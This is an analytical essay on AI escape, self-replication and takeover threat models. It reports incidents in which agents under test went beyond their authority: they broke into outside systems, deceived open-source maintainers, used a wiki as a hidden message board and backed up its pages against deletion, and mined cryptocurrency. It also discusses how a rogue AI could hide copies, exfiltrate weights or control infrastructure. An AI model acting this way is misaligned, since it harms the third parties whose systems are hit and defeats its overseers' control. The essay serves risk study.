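The agents divided up some of the work, but not smoothly. One complained that another agent's programs on Hugging Face's servers kept blocking its own and that requests to pause had gone unanswered. Other agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Thousands of copies running captured systems together would need to coordinate better than these agents did.

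Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they write that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. This is the only OpenAI case described here for which outsiders have published findings from inside the company.

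### AISI's own tests

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a case from its own research systems in which agents being tested on simulated networks took actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet so they could download tools, so this was not an escape. According to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the seven models tested, the agents' instructions were to attack three connected simulated environments, and several systems were listed as out of scope.

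AISI ran the test 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent to get malicious code into a public open-source project and deceive its maintainers. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it says harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

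Some runs had faulty instructions that led the agent to believe there was no legitimate solution. In other runs, an agent went outside the exercise even though the instructions were sound. AISI's staff shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert on 28 July. No single agent ran for very long, but before the shutdown one had left behind accounts and instructions that agents in later runs found and used.

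### Anthropic's four cases

Like AISI's incident, four cases that Anthropic has described from its own cybersecurity exercises involved Claude models. They comprised seven runs, each with between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

In the case that most concerned Anthropic, Mythos 5 affected 15 outside systems and got into a security company's database. It also tried unsuccessfully to get money for a phone number. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It had identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. An unreleased research model broke into other people's accounts and stopped when it identified them as real. In the earliest case, in January 2026, a version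 of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task.

Like the agents at Hugging Face, Opus 4.7 could operate the systems well enough to do damage but was wrong about a fact that the people responsible could have told it in one sentence.

### OpenAI's case list

OpenAI now publishes a list of its agents' misbehaviour, which by mid-October held 19 cases dating from January to 6 October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). This total is unrelated to AISI's count of actions, which happens to be the same. Many of the cases were not break-ins, although press reports call them all "rogue" incidents. The first six include a model inventing a citation and another leaving notes telling its future self not to be subservient (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

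Three of the cases added in October are more relevant. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first refused its request. In another, a model looking up public data got into an organisation's internal systems and changed them. In the third, a model being tested came across a cryptocurrency wallet it had not been given and spent some of the money to complete its task. The third case is resource acquisition on a very small scale, because the agent used the money for a single payment and only had to understand how to make one.

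OpenAI had also notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). One incident can affect many organisations, so OpenAI's shorter list of incidents may still be complete. Agents did not necessarily break into every organisation that was notified.

### A dormant wiki

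The incident closest to a takeover of an old system happened on DSEwiki, a German website for software developers that had received about 20 edits in ten years. Researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there by OpenAI's agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The activity went back to mid-May. The agents used the site to store information and exchange messages, and when the administrator began deleting their pages in June, one agent made a backup page intended to outlast the others, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*.

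This counts as functional repurposing, but wikis are designed to let visitors write pages for other visitors to read, so the agents needed hardly any program comprehension. The wiki's age mattered only because few people were watching it.

### Diverted computing power

The Hugging Face incident involved general use, because running commands on somebody else's server uses some of its computing power. Agents also used at least four other services to store and pass on data, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). None of these accounts describes an agent installing a model on a captured machine, though agents had already done this many times in laboratory tests.

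The clearest published case of an agent diverting computing power comes from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. In a paper on training an agent called ROME, the company's researchers reported that the agent had used GPUs meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency, although none of its tasks called for this. They initially mistook the resulting security alerts for an ordinary intrusion. The case shows that an agent may divert computing power without being told to. It doesn't show that an agent can take over and keep control of an unfamiliar machine, because the GPUs were Alibaba's own and the agent was already working on that system.

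### What the agents did once inside

| Case | General use | Functional repurposing | Keeping access or the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 espionage campaign | Not the aim | None reported | Agents set up ways for the operators to return |
| Medicare portal | One small test file | None reported | No evidence of continued access |
| Hugging Face | Commands on dozens of servers | None reported | Several days |
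| OpenAI's package service | Storage | Used as a message board | Agents overloaded it and staff rebuilt it |
| German wiki | Storage | Used as a message board | One agent tried to preserve its pages |
| AISI's tests | Accounts on outside services | None reported | Later agents reused the accounts |
| Anthropic's four cases | Data and accounts | None reported | None reported |

The wiki is the only one of these systems known to be old. Hugging Face, Modal and Artifactory are modern services with extensive public documentation, which a model could have learned about in training. The Australian portal is more specialised, and the agent read some of the program's own files, as a programmer new to it would. But the public accounts don't give the age of the portal's software or show how much of it the agent had to understand. None of the cases involved a bank mainframe or a water plant controller.

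In both examples of functional repurposing, agents used a place meant for storing files or pages to leave messages. This is closer to the bank thefts, in which the thieves used each bank's ordinary procedures, than to Stuxnet. The agents did show some flexibility in recognising that a package store could serve as a message board.

The agents did badly at upkeep. They relied on OpenAI's package service to communicate but overloaded it until it stopped working. OpenAI's staff then repaired it, and the agents only had to rebuild their own messages.

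The incidents in the table are not evidence that agents cannot repurpose complicated systems. Most of these agents were looking for an answer to an exercise or a piece of data. Once they had copied it, they had no reason to learn how the rest of the system worked or to keep it running.

### What is missing from the record

AI companies found most of these cases by searching records of their own agents' actions, and even that was unreliable. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it found the fourth in transcripts that the first search had left out. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, chosen more widely, and found no others of similar severity. A criminal who runs an open-weight model on private hardware leaves no such records with a developer, and the victims may never learn that an AI agent was involved. The same would be true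 of an AI that had escaped with its own weights, so the record of incidents is least complete for the cases that matter most for takeover scenarios.

These counts don't establish a general incident rate. Anthropic reported seven runs out of 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million, while AISI reported ten out of 122, or about one in 12. AISI counted only runs of a difficult hacking exercise with internet access, while Anthropic's total included many transcripts in which the agent had no hacking task and no way to reach an outside system.

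Companies also choose what to publish. OpenAI did not disclose the wiki incident until outside researchers and Reuters exposed it, then said the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI's reporting scheme is voluntary, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the US would not cover such events. Selective disclosure also makes the more open companies look worse. Of the 24 incidents that METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* took from public sources, 21 came from Anthropic's documents and three from OpenAI's. The difference probably has more to do with how much each company publishes than with how its agents behave.

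Test conditions, by contrast, make misbehaviour look more common than it is in ordinary use. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all switched off safeguards that public products have. When OpenAI later tested how often a model would attack its surroundings during ExploitGym, adding ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions cut the rate more than a hundredfold. Those safeguards don't always prevent misuse, though, since the 2025 spies used a public product. Removing safeguards also doesn't exaggerate what a model can do, which matters more to how hard a takeover would be than how often the model does it.

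A company's first account of an incident can be wrong even when the company is trying to be open. In July, Anthropic described its first three cases as closer to operational failures, in which Claude seemed to believe that the real internet was a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Such investigations rely heavily on the reasoning that models write down as they work. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of its newer Astra model reveals substantially less about potential misbehaviour, so later incidents may be harder to find and explain.

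*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs and details of an agent's tools and make them available to investigators. For judging how hard a system is to repurpose, the most useful log entry would be the time an agent spent working out what it had found. The Medicare timeline puts the whole breach within about an hour, but it does not show how much of that time the agent spent reading the portal's program files, or whether it understood them.

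## Which of the world's machines could run a capable model

Most of the world's computers are too small or too slow to run a capable AI model well, and a few large companies own most of the hardware that can. An AI looking for computing power would therefore gain little from breaking into most machines.

### What a model needs from a machine

A language model produces text one token at a time. For each token, the computer multiplies the model's weights by numbers that represent the text so far. It needs processors that can do many multiplications at once and enough memory to hold the weights. If the weights don't fit in one processor's memory, it also needs fast links to carry results between processors.

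The memory needed for a model's weights is the number of parameters times the size of each one. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, has 27 billion parameters. Developers often release weights at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, and at that size Gemma's weights take up 54 GB. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits (half a byte) cuts that to 13.5 GB. Google's own 4-bit version is slightly larger, at 14.1 GB. The rounding usually reduces accuracy, but often only slightly.

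An agent needs memory beyond what the model's weights take up, because the computer stores intermediate results for every token to avoid recomputing them. Qwen2.5-32B, the model that copied itself in Pan's experiment, stores two lists of 1,024 numbers per token in each of its 64 layers. At two bytes per number, that is about 0.26 MB per token. A 2,000-token chat takes about half a gigabyte, but a 100,000-token record of an agent's work takes 26 GB, more than the roughly 16 GB needed for the weights at 4 bits. Many newer models need less, but a machine that can run a chatbot may still have too little memory for an agent.

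A model's speed usually depends on how fast the processor can read its memory, since most models of this size use all their weights for every token. Dividing the reading speed by the size of the weights gives the maximum number of tokens per second, which real machines don't quite reach. The table shows this maximum for the 27-billion-parameter model, based on manufacturers' specifications.

| Machine | Memory | Holds 16-bit version (54 GB) | Holds 4-bit version (13.5 GB) | Speed ceiling, 4-bit version |
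|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU | 80 GB | Yes | Yes | 250 tokens per second |
| Gaming PC with an RTX 5090, a top gaming GPU | 32 GB on the GPU | No | Yes | 130 tokens per second |
| Gaming PC with a cheaper GPU | 8 GB on the GPU | No | No | – |
| Office PC with no separate GPU | 32 GB | No | Yes | 4 tokens per second |
| Small industrial controller | About 0.0001 GB | No | No | – |

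The most common amount of graphics memory in Valve's 2024 surveys of users of its gaming service Steam was 8 GB, so even the 4-bit version would not fit on a typical gaming GPU. The PC could keep the rest of the weights in its main memory, but the model would run much more slowly.

At four tokens per second, an office PC takes over four minutes to write a 1,000-token plan. Some models run faster because they use only a small part of their weights for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion at a time, which would raise the same PC's maximum speed to roughly 34 tokens per second. Someone could therefore run a weak agent on a good office computer, but it would take up about half the memory and most of the processor's time, and the user would probably complain about the slowdown.

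### Old machines and what they are still good for

Rounding a capable model's weights to fewer bits cannot make it small enough for a waterworks controller. The Siemens S7-1200, a common small controller, has roughly 100 kilobytes of working memory for its program, so the 4-bit model is about 100,000 times too big. An old office server with 8 GB of memory is also too small, though by much less.

Some legacy systems run on modern hardware, however. IBM still makes mainframes that run decades-old COBOL programs, and its z16, from 2022, can have up to 40 terabytes of memory, enough to hold any open-weight model. But a large language model would run slowly on the z16's processors, which are built for payments and similar work, with some extra circuitry for small models such as fraud detectors. Banks often pay for mainframe software according to their peak use, so the unauthorized use might show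 up on a bill.

An agent doesn't need to run its model on the machine it is working on. In the worm prototype, smaller machines sent their queries to a captured GPU machine, and an agent could work on a mainframe or a controller in the same way. Old machines may therefore matter a great deal to an AI for the records they hold, the other systems that accept their commands, or the pumps they control. Their lack of memory does little to prevent functional repurposing if the agent has a good GPU server elsewhere and a reliable connection to it.

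### How good the models that fit are

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a top gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could run models as capable as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. This is its latest estimate for consumer hardware. If the lag has stayed the same, such a GPU can now run models as capable as the best ones from some time between December 2025 and June 2026.

The later date is hard to believe, at least for hacking, since it would mean that a gaming PC could run a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI based its estimate on general benchmarks and warned that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model of any size trailed the closed ones by 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities in October 2026. A model small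 enough for one gaming GPU is presumably at least that far behind.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a similar result in July. AISI tested GLM-5.2, then the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks, and put it 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models through most of 2025. The low end of the range comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The high end comes from The Last Ones, the simulated company network, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

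The longer figure is more relevant to an agent working through an unfamiliar network, though AISI treats it as weaker evidence because AISI has fewer ranges than short tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other model tested, was five months behind on the short tasks. On the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the frontier.

NIST also found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, but its AI testing centre, CAISI, rated GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI cautioned that its own result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

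The leading open-weight models are also far too large for a gaming PC. Models in the Kimi K2 family, from the Chinese company Moonshot, have about a trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 500 GB. Seven H100 GPUs could barely hold them, so in practice an agent would want a server with eight, to leave memory for the context it builds up as it runs. Companies don't publish the sizes of their best closed models, which may well be larger. A closed model that copied its own weights out of the company could run on far fewer machines than a small open-weight model.

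### How many AI chips there are and who has them

By the end of 2025, the world's chip companies had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running, because chips take time to install. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power, so one of Google's newest chips counts as about 2.3. The totals are uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives ranges for individual chips that mostly span a factor of about two. It also leaves out gaming GPUs, which manufacturers ship by the tens of millions each year.

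The stock roughly tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026, which would bring it to about 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of this year. As a rough check, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch AI's later estimate, from July, that more than 60 very large data centres had about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed total. That implies a total of about 44 million in July, though the 12 million includes some sites under construction. The ability to run agents may be growing even faster. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) compares that growth with a 2.6-fold increase in raw computing power.

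Karnofsky's scenario involves 300 million copies of a human-level AI, each needing 10¹⁴ calculations per second. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple calculations per second at its peak, so by these totals, the chips running at the end of 2025 could have supported at most 240 to 320 million such copies. That would have required every AI chip in the world to run at full speed, which chips rarely reach when running language models. Nobody knows whether 10¹⁴ is the right figure for a human-level AI.

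Ownership of computing power is highly concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the world's total, and Chinese companies had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That leaves a little under a quarter for everyone else, including smaller cloud companies.

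The owners often rent the chips to someone else. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading AI developers were using at the end of 2025. Its central estimates add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or between 38% and 51% of the computing power running at the time.

A few companies run most of the machines suitable for AI, in large, fairly uniform groups, so the diversity of the world's computers is much less of an obstacle to an AI that wants computing power for general use. To get a tenth of the world's AI computing, it wouldn't need to learn millions of unfamiliar systems. But those companies can afford some of the best security teams in the world. An intruder might do better to steal a cloud customer's login, since the customer may be much more careless than the cloud company, though it would then get only what that customer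 could rent.

Owners of AI chips would also notice stolen capacity, since the chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). An office PC that sits idle every night attracts less attention, but it is much less useful to an AI.

### Combining different machines

An AI that couldn't get one large server might try to combine many small machines. Chips also differ between owners. Most of Google's computing power comes from TPUs, which it designs itself, while most of the other large owners' computing power comes from Nvidia GPUs. Epoch AI warns that equal numbers of H100-equivalents may not be equally useful, because chips differ in how much memory they have, how fast they can read it and how well their software works. A program written for Nvidia GPUs often needs changes before it runs well on a TPU, though Google's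 move to Arm processors suggests that such changes are manageable for someone who has the source code and tests.

Different kinds of GPU from the same manufacturer can work very well together. In *HexGen* (2024), Jiang and colleagues divided models among several kinds of Nvidia GPU, giving each one a share that suited its memory and speed. For the same budget, the mixed set could handle up to four times as many requests as a uniform set of data-centre GPUs. However, the researchers could plan around hardware they knew, while an intruder's collection would change whenever an owner restarted or disconnected a machine.

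Slow links are a bigger problem. The GPUs in an H100 server can exchange up to 900 GB per second, while an ordinary office network carries about 0.125 GB per second. *Petals* (Borzunov et al., 2022) measures how slow links affect a system that lets volunteers run a large model together over the internet. Each machine holds some of the model's layers, runs them and passes the result to the next machine. With BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, 14 small servers in Europe and North America produced about 0.8 tokens per second.

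Network delay slowed the model much more than limited bandwidth did. On 12 simulated servers, cutting bandwidth tenfold made almost no difference, since the results passed between machines are small. Raising the delay from under 5 milliseconds to 100 cut the speed from 1.24 tokens per second to 0.57, because every token has to go through all the machines in turn. A faster internet connection won't remove the delay between machines on different continents.

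Such a system can work on many requests at once, so its total output may be reasonably high even though each agent generates text slowly. At 0.8 tokens per second, an agent would need about 35 hours to write 100,000 tokens. That might be fast enough for searching old files, but GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on AISI's hardest network took only a little over five hours in total. In Zhou and Freeman's experiment, fifteen cheap television boxes were even slower, despite running a much smaller model.

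### Power, repairs and replacement

Large GPU clusters break down often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, and 58.7% to GPUs specifically. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and significant manual intervention was needed only three times.

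Training is unusually fragile because one failure can stop thousands of GPUs working on the same calculation. Running a finished model takes far fewer GPUs. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), Kokolis and colleagues at Meta found that jobs on 1,024 GPUs averaged 7.9 hours between failures, while jobs on eight averaged 47.7 days. A stolen copy on one server could probably run for weeks before a fault stopped it, and an AI with several copies would lose little if one failed.

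Hardware failures add up over several years. Meta's figures show about 246 GPU faults in roughly 2,400 GPU-years, or about a 10% chance of a fault per GPU per year. If every fault were permanent and nobody replaced anything, 59% of the GPUs would still work after five years and 35% after ten. Many faults clear after a restart, so the GPUs might last longer, but pumps, fans and network switches would fail too. Meta's software could restart a job on other machines, but it couldn't physically replace a broken GPU.

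An AI that had shut the owners out would need technicians or capable robots for repairs, and eventually new chips, which come from a small number of extremely complicated factories. It could delay both needs for years by taking more GPUs than it required and not repairing or replacing the ones that broke.

The electricity supply would need human attention sooner. OpenAI's computing needed 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. The power stations and grids that supply data centres depend on people to run and repair them. If the supply failed, a typical data centre's backup generators would run out of fuel within a few days unless somebody drove more to the site.

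## What the evidence means for threat models of escape and resource acquisition

A threat model describes who might cause harm, how, and what they would need. Published threat models of AI escape mostly assume that the AI gains resources by paying for computing, spreading across machines it has broken into, or controlling infrastructure that people depend on. Old, diverse systems hardly affect an AI that pays for computing, but they could be the main obstacle to one that tries to run a country's infrastructure.

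| Way of gaining resources | What the AI has to do with other people's systems | Where old, varied systems get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Renting or buying computing | Use standard servers as a customer | Hardly anywhere |
| Spreading across captured machines | Gain access, run its own software and stay unnoticed | Getting into unfamiliar machines and finding enough that can run a model |
| Controlling infrastructure | Redirect systems and keep them working | Nearly everywhere, unless people go on running them |

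### What an escaped agent would need

Security researchers use the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent" for an AI system that could run hacking operations for weeks or months without supervision. The minimum standard is roughly what ten experienced hackers could do in several months with up to $1 million. To survive without human help, such an agent would have to:

- set up and maintain the machines it runs on
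- coordinate its copies
- obtain computing power and money
- avoid detection and shutdown
- adapt to new defences and improve itself

The agent would also need its own weights, which it might have to steal if they were not already public or within its reach. The differences between machines that complicate setup are mainly in hardware. None of this requires the agent to understand an organization's own software, such as how a bank's systems calculate interest.

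A simple extrapolation from early 2026 suggested that AI would have the software skills for month-long tasks (about 192 working hours) near the end of 2028. It assumed that time horizons double every seven months. With METR's later doubling time of 130.8 days, starting from 60 hours in December 2026, the same calculation gives July 2027. Both dates assume success half the time on self-contained tasks, so AI would take longer to become capable of an operation that one mistake could ruin.

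### An AI that pays its way

*We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation* (Segerie, 2024) centers on whether an AI could steadily earn enough to pay for the GPU it runs on, with $1 an hour as an illustrative price. If it could, Segerie expects the number of copies to grow exponentially for a while and then level off.

An AI that earns $1 an hour only breaks even. Suppose it earns $1.10 and has to pay a day's rent of $24 in advance to start another copy. It would save that much in ten days. If every copy did the same, their number would double 36 times in a year and reach about 69 billion, far more than the world's GPUs could run. The copies would run out of paid work or affordable GPUs long before that.

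A strong model would also need more than one GPU. If it had 10 trillion parameters, its weights would take 5 TB at 4 bits per parameter and would barely fit on 63 H100s. Renting eight servers with eight GPUs each would cost about $560,000 a year at Segerie's price, though many agents could share one copy of the weights.

An AI that rented cloud servers would hardly have to deal with legacy systems, because the servers are standard and the cloud company maintains them. It might earn money by modernising a client's COBOL, but the client would supply the code and answer questions, and the AI could turn down any job that looked too hard. Its main problems would be earning enough, passing identity checks and not attracting attention. AISI's agents failed a simulated identity check in 2025, but a contributor to the forum discussion of Segerie's essay had just rented three servers, each with eight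 H100s, without any such check.

Another contributor expected people to run AIs for profit before an escaped AI could do so for itself. If an AI can earn more than it costs to run, somebody can start a company around it, keep the profit and rent more servers. An escaped AI would then have to compete for work with similar AIs whose owners have bank accounts and lawyers.

### The developer's own data centre

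The easiest machines for an AI to take over for general use are probably the ones it already works on, so it might not need to leave its developer's data centre. The data centre already has the weights, a working harness and thousands of nearly identical machines built to run such models. The agents there may use the company's tools every day, so they would have much less to learn than an intruder in a bank's systems. In two of the incidents described earlier, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a research cluster, and Alibaba's agent used the company's GPUs to mine cryptocurrency.

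The developer's own machines are among the easiest to monitor. The developer keeps records of what its agents do, knows what the machines are for and can switch them off. An AI under close monitoring might have time for only a few harmful actions before somebody intervened, while one on rented servers elsewhere could try a longer plan. The developer can also make it hard for an AI to copy itself elsewhere by limiting how much data goes out. If no more than 20 GB a day could leave unnoticed, copying 5 TB of model weights would take 250 days, and the developer might have a better model by then. The limit would do little to protect the harness, because it is far smaller than the weights.

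### Whether rogue AIs could claim 5% of all GPUs

Segerie thinks that an AI able to replicate, adapt and hide would be practically impossible to remove, because it could spread again from a single surviving copy. Attempts to delete it would tend to leave the copies best at surviving, so selection would favour self-preservation even if nobody had intended it. Segerie gives a 60% chance that this would lead to an irreversible, gradual loss of control.

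A reply posted with Segerie's essay calls autonomous replication "just not a very compelling threat model" for AIs that are not far beyond human ability. It argues that escaped AIs would have to evade the authorities constantly while improving as fast as the leading companies' models, with a small fraction of the computing power. Meanwhile, people would be giving millions of other AIs sensitive work, possibly including the development of new AIs, and some of those other AIs might be misaligned too. The greater concern, according to the reply, is AIs that subvert important institutions from inside. The reply adds that autonomous replication began as a benchmark that was easy to measure and roughly tracked other dangers, and that people later mistook it for a threat in its own right.

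Another contributor took a middle position, arguing that rogue AIs of about human ability might survive even a concerted effort to shut them down, because many GPUs are untracked and the AIs could work in dozens or hundreds of separate groups. Governments have rarely eliminated insurgencies or hacker networks completely. But the contributor explicitly did not claim that rogue AIs could get 5% of all GPUs, or enough to compete with a well-funded company. The world could probably shut them out of most of the GPU supply, and their position would get worse as manufacturers and governments handled newer chips more carefully.

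AI agents would need far less compute to survive than to hold 5% of all running AI compute. Based on Epoch AI's estimates of the chips running at the end of 2025, 5% would have been 600,000 to 800,000 H100-equivalents. One estimate is that a first highly autonomous agent would need tens to hundreds of H100s. A group with 100 would hold less than a thousandth of 1% of the total. It could be a lasting nuisance with far less compute than the leading developers have.

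Skill with old machines would not help an AI close that gap, because most of the world's AI chips are in a few companies' modern data centres. But even a small population of rogue AIs could matter at a bad moment. One participant guessed that powerful AIs at large would make a serious attempt to slow AI development 20% less likely to work. The opposing view was that any world able to carry out such a slowdown could also cut off most of the rogue AIs' computing.

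### Spreading across captured machines

The diversity of computer systems matters more to an AI that steals computing power than to one that gets it by other means, because it has to get into each machine and find a way to use it. But diversity will slow an adaptable agent less than it slowed the Mirai malware.

The shortage of suitable hardware is a firmer limit. But a machine too weak to run a model may still have enough disk space to store one, so wiping every GPU server might not remove the last copy.

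Diversity among computers and their owners limits how much an AI can capture, but it also makes the AI harder to remove. Suppose an AI has 1,000 copies, and defenders have a 99% chance of finding each one. If those chances were independent, at least one copy would almost certainly survive (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.996%). They are not fully independent, because defenders who learn to recognise one copy can look for the others. But that search is harder when the copies are on different kinds of machines with different owners. A company can check its own servers in an afternoon, but nobody can order unrelated owners in different countries to check theirs.

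Large botnets have stayed active for years under similar conditions, even though police and security companies have repeatedly tried to shut them down. A population of AIs might persist in the same way. That could change if AIs learned to improve themselves substantially with little computing power, or if a government sheltered them.

### Controlling infrastructure

In the most ambitious plans, an AI gains power over people by controlling their electricity, water or payments. It would be easier to gain that power by breaking these systems than by running them. In 2021, criminals who did not know how to run a pipeline attacked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The company shut down its pipeline as a precaution and paid them about $4.4 million.

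Holding a country to ransom is harder than extracting one payment. An AI that proves it controls a power station also shows the owner where to look for it. *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (Valeriano and Jensen, 2019) found that cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014 brought political concessions only 4% of the time, usually when accompanied by sanctions or military threats, which an escaped AI would not have.

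Causing physical damage is harder still, because many plants have mechanical safeguards, such as pressure relief valves, that no software controls. Variety in equipment might make an attack more work to carry out, but it can also slow recovery. A company can restore many office computers at once from backups, while engineers often have to reprogram industrial controllers one by one.

Lasting control would be the hardest, since each plant has its own history and nobody has shown that an AI can run one for its own purposes. The best counterargument is that an AI might not need to run the plant itself, because it could leave the operators in place. The buyer of a water company can raise prices or build a new pipeline without learning what each pump feeds, because the staff already know. Governments likewise rule countries whose computer systems no minister understands. An AI that controlled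 the money, the instructions or the managers could get most of what it wanted from old systems in the same way, and the staff would also maintain them.

This reply considerably weakens the idea that obscure software protects us. It also means that the AI would need to get people to obey it instead of understanding the programs itself. Staff can refuse, stall or call the police, and they have more power when the software is poorly documented. The AI would also have to know enough to tell whether they were following its instructions. Relying on staff would not work for an AI that plans to do without people.

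Owners may remove much of the difficulty themselves when they deploy AI agents on their systems. A bank that uses an AI agent gives it an account and the manuals, connects it to the mainframe and corrects its mistakes. If that agent were misaligned, it would start with nearly everything an intruder lacks. Old and unusual software therefore gives less protection against this route than against the others described here.

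### How the odds affect an AI's incentives

Whether an AI would try any of this depends partly on its chance of success. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that classic accounts of AI risk, such as Bostrom's, rely heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over the world very easily and by many routes. Such an AI would have little to lose by trying, and if people blocked one route, it would take another. If takeover is difficult, a rational AI also has to consider how bad failure would be and how well it could do by cooperating.

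In a simplified version, let *S* be the value the AI places on a successful takeover, *F* the value of a failed one and *B* the value of its best peaceful alternative. Trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above

(*B* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*)

If *S* is 100, *B* is 60 and *F* is 0, the attempt is worthwhile only if the AI's chance of success is more than 60%. Suppose its plan requires it to repurpose 20 systems, with a 97% chance of success on each. If the systems are so alike that the same method works on all or none of them, the plan's overall chance of success is still about 97%. If they are so different that the chances are independent, it falls to 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, and the attempt is no longer worthwhile.

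Diverse computer systems could deter an AI even if they would not reliably stop it. They may also leave the AI fewer workable routes, so training it not to hack or deceive would cover a larger share of them. Deterrence is weak for modest aims such as secretly renting one server, because few things need to go right and failure may have only minor consequences for the AI. Carlsmith accepts that sufficiently powerful AIs might still find takeover easy.

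The argument also depends on the AI judging its odds reasonably well. The agents that broke into Hugging Face risked discovery to get answers that most of them already had, so we can't count on an AI to avoid a risk that isn't worth taking.

### How safety frameworks treat replication

AI companies have given autonomous replication a less central place in their safety policies since 2023, although agents have become much better at it. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for dangerous abilities, required stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for any model that showed certain precursors of autonomous replication. The October 2024 version reduced these precursors to a "checkpoint". A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that the company had not explained the change. Another critique, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, pointed out that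 the policy no longer aimed at containment, which covers a model copying itself out, and covered only security against theft.

In the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) says it made the 2024 changes because the first year had shown a general need for more flexibility. When it rewrote the policy again in February 2026, it said it wanted to keep what had worked, improve the rest and be more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). The summaries of that version and of the three updates made by May cover chemical and biological weapons, outside review and AI that speeds up AI research, but not autonomous replication. Anthropic has also begun to publish reports on the risk that its models might sabotage work from inside, which is closer to the danger in a developer's own data centre.

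OpenAI originally assessed "model autonomy" alongside biological, chemical and cyber risks, according to its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* reduced the closely tracked abilities to three: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Autonomous replication became a research category. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that research categories could lead to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria for tracking. A tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

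In his *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that a company can't defend only against dangers it can describe in detail. The forum debate gives OpenAI's position some support, since a copy of a model does no harm merely by existing. But replication can now be measured. Less than a year after OpenAI's decision, Anthropic released a model that produced a working copy in 81% of Palisade's runs.

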